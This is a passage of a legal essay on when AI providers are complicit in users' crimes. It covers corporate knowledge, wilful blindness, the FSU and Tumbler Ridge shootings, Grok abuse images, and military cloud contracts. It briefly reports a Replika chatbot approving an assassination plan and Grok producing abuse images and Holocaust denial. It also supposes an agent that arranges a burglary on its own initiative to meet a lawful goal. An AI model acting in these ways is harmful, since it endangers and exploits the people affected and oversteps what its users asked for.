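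The victim's case is much stronger if the manager had already received the analyst's report and kept the account open for the revenue. The provider would have known which account was committing fraud and seen the messages, so it would lack the excuse that persuaded Sotomayor to rule for Cox. Most of the *Halberstam* factors also favour the victim. This kind of fraud depends on convincing writing, which the model supplied, and the provider kept supplying it after the report. The provider could respond that it was not present and dealt with the ring only at arm's length.

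A court that follows the *Restatement* should hold the provider liable for losses that its help contributed to after the manager's decision, but not for earlier ones. Under *Taamneh* the result is less certain. The provider would argue that it charged the ring the ordinary price, gave it no special treatment and was merely indifferent. The victim has the stronger argument, because the manager considered this account and chose to keep helping it, practically certain of what the help was for, rather than overlooking it among a million others. If the report had shown only that the account looked suspicious, the provider would probably win.

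The result could also change if the ring reached the model through an integrator's app. A report that some unidentified users of the app were committing fraud would put the provider in much the same position as Cox with its regional internet companies. The integrator would be at greater risk of liability if it could see which user was sending the messages.

The impersonated banks might sue as well. If the ring's emails copied text from a bank's website, a copyright claim against the provider would probably fail under *Cox*, even after the analyst's report, unless the provider had encouraged the copying. But a trademark claim over the same emails could succeed under *Inwood*, because the provider kept supplying a customer it knew was using the bank's name and logo to deceive people.

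## When an AI company counts as knowing about a user's crime

Like most claims against an accessory, the banks' trademark claim depends on what the provider knew about the ring. But an AI company may have thousands of employees, and its software handles far more conversations than they could read. To apply a knowledge standard to such a company, a court must first decide whose knowledge counts and how strong a suspicion must be to count as knowledge.

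### From statistics to a decision

A company that hosts a model usually learns about abuse in stages, and at first it may know only the overall pattern. In the first half of 2025, OpenAI sent about 75,000 reports to the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. Each report concerned particular content, so OpenAI had specific knowledge of those cases. The total gives it only general knowledge of abuse by users it has not caught.

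General knowledge that some users are breaking the law may not be enough to make a company liable, even where abuse is common. In *Tiffany v. eBay* (2010), the jeweller showed that a significant share of the "Tiffany" silver on the auction site was counterfeit. The Second Circuit still ruled for eBay on contributory trademark infringement, because eBay took down the listings that Tiffany reported and did not know which of the others were fake.

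A company that receives a complaint learns about one account. In April 2026 a woman told a San Francisco court that her former boyfriend had used ChatGPT to harass her. The judge ordered OpenAI to keep his account locked until a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* (2026). After a complaint like hers, a company knows that somebody has accused an identifiable user, but not whether the accusation is true. It has much better evidence if the complaint includes the messages themselves.

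Automated flags also vary in strength as evidence. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) lists several detection tools, including classifiers, reasoning models and hash-matching, which compares a file's digital fingerprint with those of known files. A match with a known abuse image is close to proof of what the file contains, but when a classifier flags a conversation about guns, the user may be writing a thriller. In either case, nobody learns anything from the flag until someone opens it.

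At OpenAI, trained reviewers then read the flagged material and the surrounding conversation. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or refer the case for deeper investigation. The company tells the police when it finds an "imminent and credible risk" to others. A reviewer who concludes that a user is committing fraud has specific knowledge, while one who writes "possible fraud, unclear" is aware only of a risk.

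If the company keeps the account open after learning of the crime, it goes on helping someone it knows to be a criminal. If it closes the account but doesn't call the police, it may have breached a separate duty to warn, but it is hard to call it an accessory to what the user does next without its help.

The table shows which rules the company's knowledge could satisfy if it kept serving the user. Each row adds to the ones above it.

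| What the company has | Rules on accessories that this could satisfy |
|---|---|
| Statistics on abuse | None |
| A detailed complaint, or a flag that nobody has read | Rules that cover what a supplier should have known, such as the Swiss rule applied to BNP Paribas, and possibly American trademark law |
| A reviewer who thinks a crime probable | New York's facilitation offence, if the help contributes to a felony |
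| A reviewer who is practically certain | English and French criminal law, and American tort law if the help is substantial |
| A decision-maker who wants the crime to succeed | American federal law on aiding and abetting |

### Wilful blindness

A company could try to avoid the lower rows of this table by making sure nobody opens the flags. The leading American case on such conduct, *Global-Tech v. SEB* (2011), was about a deep fryer. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer owned by Global-Tech, wanted to supply fryers to the American company Sunbeam. It bought one of the French firm SEB's fryers in Hong Kong, where they carried no American patent markings, and copied everything but the cosmetic features. Then it hired a lawyer to check for patent problems without telling him about the copying. He found none, Sunbeam sold the fryers in the United States, and SEB sued Pentalpha for inducing infringement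 of its patent.

The Supreme Court held that inducement requires knowledge that the induced acts infringe a patent, but it upheld the verdict against Pentalpha by eight votes to one. Justice Alito wrote that wilful blindness can satisfy the knowledge requirement only if the defendant believes there is a high probability that a fact exists and takes deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. He rejected the lower court's test of "deliberate indifference" to a known risk because it would cover someone who saw only a risk and did nothing to avoid finding out more. Pentalpha met the stricter test. Its president held many American patents himself and could not explain why he had withheld information from the lawyer, except that it would let the company plead ignorance later. Justice Anthony Kennedy dissented, arguing that wilful blindness is not knowledge and that judges should not stretch a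 statute to cover it.

The *Model Penal Code*'s rule, in section 2.02(7), also requires awareness of a high probability, but it is easier to meet because it does not require deliberate avoidance. Suppose a manager receives screenshots of the fraud ring's messages, thinks the complaint is almost certainly right, and leaves it in her inbox. She knows about the fraud under the Code, but under *Global-Tech* the ring's victims would have to argue that she left the complaint there deliberately to avoid finding out.

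Both rules require the defendant to actually believe that a particular fact is highly probable. Under either rule, a suspicion about customers in general does not count as knowledge about one of them. Wilful blindness also cannot substitute for purpose, so it does not help a prosecutor in a court that follows Learned Hand in requiring purpose.

An AI provider may agree to keep no customer data for reasons other than avoiding knowledge. If it offers zero retention to a hospital, for example, it keeps patients' details out of its logs, and it has no particular reason to suspect the hospital of wrongdoing. The file-sharing service in the *Aimster* copyright case (2003) did have reason to suspect its users. Its encryption hid from it what they were exchanging, and Judge Richard Posner refused to let it rely on the resulting ignorance. But its own tutorial used copyrighted songs as examples of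 files to share, so it had other reasons to know what they were doing.

The standard contract should therefore not qualify as wilful blindness, even if a company lawyer recommended it in an email because logs create liability. That email would look bad to a jury, but it wouldn't show that anyone suspected a particular customer. But if a bank tells a sales manager that one of his customers is impersonating it, and he believes the bank and then moves that customer to zero retention, he has met both of Alito's conditions. A provider could also be wilfully blind without changing the contract. If a manager at OpenAI strongly suspected a customer but told his staff not to use the company's right to withdraw zero retention, he would be in much the same position as Pentalpha's president.

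### Whose knowledge is the company's

The sales manager's state of mind matters in a suit against the company only if the law attributes it to the company. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) describes two ways courts have done this. The first makes a company responsible for what employees do within the scope of their jobs, a rule the Supreme Court extended to federal crimes in a 1909 case about illegal railway rebates. The second attributes to the company only the intent of its senior officers.

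American civil law takes the broader approach to knowledge. Under ordinary agency rules, a company counts as knowing what an employee knows if the fact matters to that employee's duties. The company therefore counts as knowing what an abuse reviewer finds, even if no executive hears about it. If a cook in the staff canteen recognises a user's name from the news, the company does not count as knowing, because the fact doesn't matter to the cook's duties.

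English criminal law has traditionally been much narrower. In *Tesco v Nattrass* (1971), the House of Lords refused to attribute a branch manager's failings to the supermarket chain because he was not part of its "directing mind". Parliament widened the rule in 2023 for economic crimes, including fraud, so a senior manager's offence can now be attributed to the company. French law makes a company liable for offences that its governing bodies or representatives commit on its behalf. If a junior reviewer discovers a user's crime, an American court might therefore treat the company as knowing about it, while a court in London or Paris might not until she told someone more senior. The narrower rules protect a company from being convicted over one careless employee, but they also give it a reason to keep senior staff from learning about wrongdoing.

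It is less clear whether a court can add together what several employees know. In *United States v. Bank of New England* (1987), a customer withdrew more than $10,000 in cash on 31 occasions by presenting several smaller cheques at once, and the bank did not file the reports the law required. The trial judge told the jury that the bank knew the sum of what its employees knew. The First Circuit approved, reasoning that companies divide up information and should not escape liability by doing so. The D.C. Circuit was much more sceptical in a 2010 case against Science Applications International, a government contractor accused of making false claims for payment. It refused to let the government prove a guilty state of mind by combining facts that different employees knew innocently.

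The two rulings are compatible, because the bank had a duty to report, there was evidence that individual staff knew about that duty, and the judges treated wilfulness as a separate requirement. For complicity, the D.C. Circuit's caution seems right. Suppose one of the provider's employees knows that the fraud ring pays with a dozen different cards, another has received a vague complaint from a bank, and a third has noticed that the account sends messages only at night. If none of them suspects fraud, nobody has chosen to help a fraudster. A court should reach a different result if managers kept the three apart because they feared what the employees would work out together, but that is wilful blindness, which a court can find without adding together what each employee knew.

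### Whether a model can know on the company's behalf

Sometimes only the model has detected the user's plan. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text might include the inference that the user seems to be choosing a target. Researchers can sometimes find signs of such an inference in a model's internal activity even when the model doesn't write it down. If an employee had drawn the same inference while doing her job, American agency law would attribute it to the company.

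There is little legal authority on whether software can take the employee's place, and most of it is against the idea. Under the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a computer program is an instrument of the person who uses it and cannot be an agent in the legal sense. The closest judicial ruling is Singapore's *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), in which a trading program had sold cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market price after a fault on an exchange. The exchange argued that the program's owner must have known the buyers were making a mistake. The Court of Appeal looked for that knowledge in the programmer, not the program, and found he had none. However, the program was deterministic, meaning it always produced the same output from the same input, and the trial judge had suggested that the law might develop differently for systems that could be said to have minds of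 their own.

In 2021, guards at Windsor Castle arrested Jaswant Singh Chail, who was carrying a crossbow. He had told a companion chatbot on the Replika app that he was an assassin and meant to kill the Queen, and the chatbot had replied approvingly. Krook (2026), in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, thinks that a person who had sent those replies would probably have been an accessory, since very little encouragement is enough under English law. The English judge who sentenced Chail did not decide whether anyone was responsible for the chatbot's replies.

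Proposals to go further are so far only arguments. Sheppard suggests prosecuting the "functional equivalent" of a guilty mind when a chatbot has full knowledge of a foreseeable crime and still gives answers that plainly help. She admits that this leaves open whom to punish. Mukherjee and Chang would use a system's observable behaviour as evidence about the people who built and deployed it, without treating the system as a legal person. Its predictions would count as evidence of their foresight, and its safeguards as evidence of the care they took. This is a sensible way to investigate whether a developer was negligent, but it is much less useful for showing that the developer knew about one user, because a model can recognise a plan that nobody who trained it had heard of.

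The better argument for attribution is that it would be odd if a company counted as knowing less because it had replaced human moderators with software. If OpenAI uses reasoning models to detect abuse, those models do a job that moderators would otherwise do. The argument is stronger where the company lets a system close accounts without a human check, since it then trusts the output enough to act on it. On the other hand, a model may produce the same sentence about a murderer and a novelist, and how often it is wrong matters a great deal. The more fundamental objection is that complicity is a judgement on someone who could have withheld help and chose not to, and nobody has made that choice about a particular user until a person sees the model's output.

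Evidence of a user's crime that sits in the company's systems, unseen by any employee, is more like an unread letter in the post room than an employee's belief. It shows what the company could have learned, which matters in a negligence suit. It can also support a finding of wilful blindness if someone strongly suspected what the evidence would show and told staff not to look.

### An agent that hires strangers

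AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, make the question harder. Krook describes an agent that commits a crime by hiring people through online labour platforms, none of whom knows what the others are doing. At least one website, RentAHuman, already lets agents advertise for people to hire. One listing offered payment for meeting a man outside a Barcelona club with a cold Pepsi.

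Suppose a user tells an agent to arrange a warehouse burglary. The agent pays one person to photograph the back door, another to rent a van and a third to collect some boxes and drive them across town. Under the principle of innocent agency, someone who uses an unwitting person to commit a crime is treated as having committed it himself. The user is therefore the principal, and the driver is innocent unless he realises the boxes are stolen. The provider could be an accessory to the user's crime, but only if someone at the company knew of it. The agent's log may be the only record of the whole plan. A provider that runs the agent on its own servers might have that log, but a publisher of model weights would not.

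The user may also have asked for something lawful, such as a cheap supply of electrical goods, and the agent may have chosen burglary by itself. The provider then has not helped a guilty principal, because the driver is innocent, the user did not want a crime and the law does not treat software as a criminal. Krook calls this a responsibility gap. He proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is to the public at large. Strict liability for the workers seems harsh, since the man with the Pepsi has no good way to find out whether he is part of a plot. The provider is in a better position to find out. If its engineers learn that an agent has arranged one burglary and leave it running unchanged, prosecutors might accuse them of their own recklessness, without needing to prove complicity.

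### The Florida State University shooting

Florida prosecutors are testing how far existing law on accessories extends. In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and injured several others at Florida State University. Michigan Public's *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting* (2026) reports that the state's attorney general, James Uthmeier, said the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, had asked ChatGPT which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus. Sheppard adds that, earlier on the day of the attack, Ikner asked how the country would react to a shooting at his university.

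In April 2026 Florida Attorney General James Uthmeier opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI. His office relied on the state's rule that anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime is as responsible as the perpetrator (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT*, 2026). Prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users' threats, its rules on reporting crimes to the police, and lists of its managers and ChatGPT staff. Uthmeier said he wanted to establish "who knew what, designed what or should have done more" (Fox Business, *Florida launches criminal probe into whether chatbot aided suspect*). OpenAI has replied that ChatGPT gave factual information and is not responsible for the shooting (Ars Technica, *Florida sues OpenAI, Sam Altman after multiple ChatGPT-linked murders*, 2026).

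"Who knew what" is the right place to start, but knowledge may not be enough. Florida's standard jury instruction requires an accessory to have consciously intended the crime to be done. Uthmeier may be right in saying that ChatGPT would be facing murder charges if it were a person, but the chat logs show only what the accused man typed and what the software answered. Prosecutors would need to find someone at OpenAI who read his questions in time, and they have not publicly identified anyone who did. Policies and staff lists could show that the company expected some users to plan attacks, but not that it knew about this one.

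Prosecutors might do better to accuse OpenAI of its own crime. Just Security discusses *People v. Knoller*, a California case about a woman whose dogs killed a neighbour after about 30 earlier incidents in which they had been out of control or had threatened people or other dogs. She did not want anyone to die, but she knew she was endangering life. Such a charge would depend on what OpenAI's managers knew about the danger of their product rather than about one user. It would still be difficult, because Knoller was holding the dogs' lead, whereas OpenAI's managers would be further removed from the user's crime.

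Florida's civil suit, filed in June, already takes this approach. The state accuses OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, of ignoring warnings from inside and outside the company and falsely assuring users that ChatGPT was safe, according to Associated Press' *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman* (2026). The suit's ten counts include deceptive trade practices, negligence and strict liability, as ABA Journal's *Florida AG brings 'first-in-the-nation state-led lawsuit' against OpenAI and its CEO* reports. None of those three claims requires proof that OpenAI knew what the accused man was planning.

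A federal judge returned Florida's suit against OpenAI to the state courts in September (Mealey's, *Judge Sends Florida's Suit Against OpenAI Back To State Court*, 2026). Later that month, Florida asked for an order halting ChatGPT's development (Walker and Lotz, *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development*, 2026). The criminal investigation was still open in early September, and Attorney General Uthmeier has said he will seek new criminal penalties for companies whose AI products aid crimes (News Service of Florida, *Florida's attorney general seeks new penalties for chatbot companies abetting crimes*, 2026).

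### Tumbler Ridge

In the Canadian case, employees did read the conversations. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed five students and a teacher at a school in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, after killing her mother and half-brother at home. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, Ann O'Leary, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy, wrote that an automated system had detected the attacker's ChatGPT account in June 2025, human reviewers had examined it, and the company had banned her (O'Leary, 2026). According to the letter, OpenAI did not call the police because it "did not identify credible and imminent planning". The attacker opened a second account, which OpenAI says it discovered only after her name became public.

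The victims give a different account of the review. Seven families sued OpenAI and Altman in April, and people who were at the school filed 30 more complaints in September (Bond, 2026, *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety*). They allege that OpenAI's investigators found a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the police, but that the company overruled them. The April plaintiffs say the company did so because it feared a warning would set a precedent, Legal Newsline reports. The September plaintiffs blame Chris Lehane's department, which handles public relations. OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, called it "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the original decision, and denied that political or public relations concerns had played a part. Altman has apologised for not alerting the police, DW reports.

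If the investigators reached that conclusion, agency law would attribute their knowledge to OpenAI, whether or not an executive agreed. OpenAI could answer that its managers reviewed the same evidence and honestly judged that she was not planning an attack. Under the *Model Penal Code*, a person who actually believes that a fact does not exist does not know it. This answer would fail if the managers accepted the finding and were worried only about the precedent, so the reason for overruling the investigators, if anyone did, matters as much as the decision itself.

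Timing is a bigger problem for the aiding-and-abetting claim. OpenAI learned about the conversations after the first account had received its answers, and then closed it. Any later help came through the second account, and the plaintiffs would have to show that somebody at OpenAI knew whose it was. They might argue that the company's records, taken together, already connected the two accounts, since OpenAI found the second one soon after her name became public. This is the *Bank of New England* argument, and it faces the same objection, that nobody may have made the connection before the attack.

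The claim that OpenAI should have warned the police does not depend on OpenAI being complicit in the attack. In *Tarasoff* (1976), California's Supreme Court held that a therapist whose patient threatens an identifiable person must take reasonable care to protect that person. To apply this rule to OpenAI, a court would have to extend it from therapists to chatbot companies, and perhaps from one threatened person to a whole school. O'Leary wrote that under its revised rules OpenAI would now refer the banned account to the police. This suggests a warning was feasible, but it doesn't show that anyone knew in June 2025 that an attack was coming.

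None of these claims has been proved. British Columbia filed its own suit in California in September, and its attorney general said OpenAI had refused to give the province the attacker's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*). Without that history, outsiders can't judge whether the threat was as clear as the plaintiffs allege.

### Grok and abuse images

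In Europe, the dispute about knowledge has centred on images made by Grok, the social network X's chatbot. Around the start of 2026, users discovered that Grok would turn photographs of real people, including children, into revealing images. Paris prosecutors were already investigating X over its algorithms and over posts by Grok denying the Holocaust. They added the images to the inquiry, searched X's French offices in February, and summoned its owner, Elon Musk, and its former chief executive, Linda Yaccarino, to voluntary interviews in April. The suspected offences include complicity in possessing and distributing child abuse images. X denied wrongdoing and called the search political. Nobody had been charged when the prosecutors issued the summonses.

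French law requires an accomplice to act knowingly, and Musk wrote in January that he was not aware of any naked images of minors that Grok had made. But Grok posted many of its pictures in public replies to users' public requests, so a complaint could identify both the image and the user who had asked for it. If X left the images up after one of its managers had seen such complaints, it could hardly compare itself to eBay. Prosecutors may not need to prove complicity for every offense. Because Grok published pictures from its own account, X looks more like a principal offender than an internet provider does. Grok also generated the text of the Holocaust denial itself, whatever a user had asked for.

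*Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers*, by Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues (2026) at the University of Passau and the Bavarian cybercrime prosecutor's office, examines how German law would treat a provider whose model is used to commit a crime. Computer scientists wrote a scenario in which a user in Germany downloads a general-purpose image model and makes abuse images with it, and varied details such as whether the provider hosted the model, stored its outputs or moderated them. Two prosecutors and two legal scholars analysed each version separately, then resolved their disagreements. They concluded that the user is the main offender, but that the person legally responsible for the model can be guilty of aiding the user if that person at least foresaw and accepted the abuse.

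They also conclude that banning abuse images in the terms of use does not protect the provider, and may even help to prove that it foresaw and accepted the risk. Up-to-date safeguards usually do protect it, they say, while weak or missing ones suggest acceptance. For a downloadable model, the safeguards must be in place when the user downloads it. For a hosted model, they must be in place at every request. Storing illegal images is not an offence until the provider actually knows of them, but it must then remove them without delay. In the university's press release, Haimerl (2026) quotes one of the researchers, Steffen Herbold, as doubting whether X had done enough by limiting Grok's image tool to paying users.

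This is argument, though it comes partly from prosecutors who might bring such cases. The point about safeguards is persuasive, because safeguards show what a provider did about a risk it had seen. The point about terms of use is weaker. Almost every provider bans abuse, and although a ban shows that the provider foresaw abuse, it can be read at least as naturally as a refusal to accept it. The Federal Court of Justice's decision on the bank staff who helped tax evaders also favours providers, because under it someone who gives everyday help and thinks a crime merely possible is normally innocent. A company that sells an image model to everyone could fit that description, unless it knew that the risk was very high. X would find it hard to deny knowing that about Grok after the first weeks of January.

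### The man with the chatbot

The company in the third example knew far less than OpenAI allegedly did in the Tumbler Ridge case. Only its software had processed the man's questions before the attack. Under existing authorities, the company did not know of his plan and is not an accessory to the killings under either a purpose or a knowledge standard. The chatbot's refusals to answer some of his questions do not change that, because the company had trained the model to refuse dangerous requests in general and no person had made any decision about this man.

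The victims' families could still sue for negligence. If a classifier had flagged the conversations on the first evening, they could ask why nobody opened the flag during the following week. The reason might be a backlog, a badly set threshold or a decision to save money on reviewers. Such carelessness would not make the company an accomplice to murder. But a court that requires only knowledge might find the company to be an accomplice if a manager who already believed the man was planning to kill gave an instruction to leave that particular flag unopened.

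## Armies and governments as customers

A company that sells AI to an army knows who its customer is, unlike the company whose chatbot answered the unknown attacker. Like the police ministry's supplier, it can learn a good deal about the army's plans while negotiating the contract but very little afterwards, especially if the army runs the system on a classified network.

The principal's wrong is also harder to establish. A government usually says that its strikes and wiretaps are lawful, whereas a fraud ring does not argue that fraud is legal. A court may take years to decide whether the government is right, or may never decide. The company's managers may honestly believe the government. If the customer is the company's own government, it may also press the company to sell or to drop its limits on use.

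### Microsoft and Unit 8200

In January 2025 journalists reported that the Israeli military had greatly increased its use of Microsoft's cloud and AI services during the war in Gaza. Microsoft (2025) responded in May that it had interviewed dozens of employees, hired an outside firm, and found no evidence that anyone had used its technology to harm people there. It described its dealings with Israel's Ministry of Defense as a standard commercial relationship. It had also given emergency help with rescuing hostages after the Hamas attack of 7 October 2023, approving some requests and refusing others.

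Microsoft acknowledged large gaps in this review. It could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, or what the ministry did on government clouds that other companies supported, so its finding of "no evidence" did not cover either.

On 6 August 2025 the *Guardian*, the magazine *+972* and the Hebrew outlet Local Call reported that Unit 8200, an Israeli military intelligence unit, was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud platform, Azure. The unit's internal slogan was "a million calls an hour". By July, according to the reporters, Azure held 11,500 terabytes of Israeli military data, mostly in the Netherlands, equivalent to about 200 million hours of audio. Sources in the unit said officers had used the recordings to plan airstrikes and justify arrests. Microsoft engineers, some of them veterans of the unit, had allegedly helped it build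 a separate area of Azure to its specifications.

The Israeli military replied that Microsoft was not working with it on storing or processing data, and never had been. Israel also says that its surveillance prevents attacks and that its forces follow the law of war. Microsoft said it had not known that the unit was recording civilians' calls. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, had met the unit's commander in 2021, but the company said he did not know what kind of data the unit planned to store.

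Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling to conduct a second review. On 25 September, before the review was finished, the company's president, Brad Smith, told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that Microsoft had disabled certain cloud storage and AI services for a unit of the ministry. The reviewers had examined Microsoft's own accounts, documents and messages without opening any of the ministry's files. They found support for parts of the *Guardian*'s report, including evidence about the ministry's storage in the Netherlands. Smith acknowledged that the newspaper's sources had information Microsoft could not access because of its privacy commitments to customers.

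By then Unit 8200 had probably moved the recordings out of the Netherlands. According to reporting excerpted by the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, it appears to have done so within days of the August article, and intelligence sources said it planned to use Amazon's cloud. Neither Amazon nor the Israeli military responded to the *Guardian*'s questions about this. Microsoft may have ended its own help without ending the surveillance, but an accessory is responsible only for the help it gives.

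In 2026, the general manager of Microsoft's Israeli subsidiary and senior staff in its governance department left, and Microsoft put the subsidiary under its French management, according to IHRB's *Business responsibility in the Israeli-Palestine conflict* (2026). IHRB, a think tank on business and human rights, writes that some engineers apparently knew the data included raw intelligence, and that staff in Israel may have concealed information from the first review.

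If Microsoft employees kept quiet about what they knew, the company could still count as knowing it. American agency law makes an exception only for an employee who acts solely for his own purposes or those of someone other than his employer. An engineer who kept quiet to protect a valuable contract would not fall under that exception, though one who did so purely out of loyalty to his old unit might.

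### What a warning letter proves

On 2 December 2025, legal groups sent Nadella and Smith the Abolitionist Law Center's *Notice of Exposure to Liability for Involvement in Grave Human Rights Violations* (2025). They warned that Microsoft and its officers risked criminal and civil liability for aiding genocide, war crimes and crimes against humanity in Gaza. They relied on the knowledge standard from *Furundžija* and argued that Microsoft had been on notice since at least January 2024 because of court rulings, United Nations reports and its own employees' protests. They also listed services that they believed were still running. These included messaging for the air force unit that manages a database of potential targets, and technology behind a registry that tracks Palestinians' movements.

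Israel denies committing genocide, and the letter overstates what one of its main sources found. The letter says that the International Court of Justice found it "plausible" in January 2024 that Israel was committing genocide. Joan Donoghue, the Court's president at the time, later explained that the judges had found it plausible that Palestinians had a right to protection from genocide, and had not decided whether the accusation itself was plausible.

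Under a purpose standard, the letter changes almost nothing, because being accused does not change a company's purpose. If Microsoft carried on as before, judges who followed *Talisman* would still ask whether it wanted the abuses to happen. The work its engineers allegedly tailored for Unit 8200 would be much better evidence of purpose.

The letter matters more under a knowledge standard, but it is not enough by itself because it proves only that Microsoft's executives received certain allegations, not that they believed them. The allegations also vary in strength. The claim that Israel is committing crimes and that Microsoft sells to Israel gives Microsoft something close to general knowledge about dozens of military units. The claim about the target database connects a named service with a named unit, although sending messages is less direct involvement than choosing a target, and some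 of the targets may be lawful.

The letter would be most useful for proving wilful blindness. Suppose an executive read it, thought it highly probable that the air force unit was using Azure for unlawful strikes, and told staff not to look into it. He would meet both conditions in *Global-Tech*. Microsoft's rule against opening customers' files is not such an instruction, because it protects every customer. But the September review produced evidence without breaking that rule, so the rule would be a poor excuse for not checking Microsoft's own records about the other units.

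A court that asks what a supplier should have known, as the New York court did when it applied Swiss law to BNP Paribas, could count an unanswered letter against Microsoft even if nobody at Microsoft believed it. Under any of these standards, the letter matters only for help Microsoft gave after receiving it. Two of the American statutes the groups relied on have also been of little use since the Supreme Court ruled for Cisco six months later.

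### Project Nimbus

Google and Amazon have a larger contract with Israel, Project Nimbus, which dates from 2021 and is worth about $1.2 billion. Under it, they supply cloud services to Israeli ministries and other public bodies. The *Guardian* and its partners reported in October 2025 that the contract forbids the companies to restrict Israel's use of their products, even if Israel breaks their terms of service. They also reported a secret arrangement for the companies to alert Israel through coded payments if a foreign court made them hand over Israeli data in secret.

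Google called the idea that it would evade its legal obligations "categorically wrong", and Amazon denied having any process for getting around its confidentiality duties. Israel's finance ministry said the suggestion that it makes companies break the law was baseless. Google has also said for years that ministries using Nimbus agree to its acceptable use policy and that the contract is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military work on weapons or intelligence.

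If the reported ban on restrictions exists, it would not excuse a company that learned a ministry was using its servers for a crime, because a contract cannot make it lawful to help commit one. In *Tesch*, the technician Drosihn was acquitted partly because he had no power over the gas deliveries, but a company that agrees to such a clause chooses to give up its power to stop the service. The clause would not amount to wilful blindness either, because the company gives up control of the service but not necessarily information about it. The company would, however, have to choose between breaching the contract and risking complicity.

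### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The customer that objected to Anthropic's restrictions was the company's own government. American defence and intelligence agencies had used its model, Claude, since 2024. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out the undisputed facts. Anthropic's terms for military users allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. Anthropic could not enforce these limits in practice, because it could not see the military's prompts, and it could not change or shut down a model once the military had installed it. A monitoring tool scored the prompts for risk, but Anthropic had no access to the scores.

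In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic permit "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on autonomous weapons and surveillance. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that lawmakers had not anticipated what AI could do when they wrote the existing surveillance laws. On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave him three days to agree. If he refused, the Pentagon would label Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which would shut it out of military work, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the limits.

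Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the military six months to phase them out. He threatened "major civil and criminal consequences" if the company was unhelpful during that time, so it risked penalties for withdrawing early.

The government mainly argued that a private company should not have a veto over lawful military decisions. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, adds that armed forces cannot plan around a vendor that reserves control over how they use an essential tool. This is a serious argument for buying from someone else, which Anthropic never disputed the Pentagon's right to do, but a weaker one for treating the company as a potential saboteur.

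Hegseth used two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation in March and ruled against the government on 27 August. She held that it had unlawfully punished Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it a fair process, and misused a statute meant for use against adversaries who might sabotage military systems. The D.C. Circuit declined in April to suspend the second designation during an active war, and on 25 September it upheld that designation by two to one. Judge Gregory Katsas found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that keeping Claude in its systems was a security risk, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

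Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, and the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* still listed it as ongoing in mid-November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing because it has reversed rulings that favored the executive in three major cases since 2018.

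Neither court had to consider complicity, but the dispute affects what a military supplier can know. The Pentagon complained, among other things, that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. Judge Lin noted that the record did not show what the concern was, and that Amodei had confirmed the company had no objection. If a customer treats such questions as hostile, its suppliers have a commercial reason to stop asking them.

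An "all lawful uses" clause would not protect a supplier that knew about a crime. The clause leaves the customer to judge what is lawful, and the police ministry could truthfully agree to it because the ministry's arrests are lawful under its own law. Anthropic's refusal to sign such a clause is some evidence that it did not want the uses it had prohibited. But Anthropic could not check whether the military respected its limits, so it could not learn from them what the military was doing.

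If Hegseth had used the Defense Production Act, Anthropic could have argued that it had no choice. Under the Rome Statute, duress excuses only someone who acts under a threat of death or serious injury, so fear of losing a business is not enough. The Nuremberg tribunal that tried Friedrich Flick was more lenient. It acquitted four executives of using forced labour that the Nazi state had imposed on their factories. It convicted Flick and Bernhard Weiss because Weiss, with Flick's approval, had sought a larger production quota and prisoners of war to help fill it. By that reasoning, a provider that did only what the government compelled would have a better defence than one that offered improvements.

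A government can also protect the companies it presses for help. In 2008 Congress gave immunity to telephone companies that had assisted with warrantless surveillance after the attacks of 11 September 2001. That kind of immunity applies in American courts but not in foreign or international ones.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the day after Trump's order and the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. More than 150 people died, at least 123 of them children, according to *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), a newsletter article that relays a Bloomberg investigation. The officials Bloomberg cited blamed flawed intelligence, old satellite images and staffing cuts as well as overreliance on AI, the only cause named in the headline.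 Members of Congress demanded the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), but the Pentagon had still not released them by 26 November, according to Newsweek.

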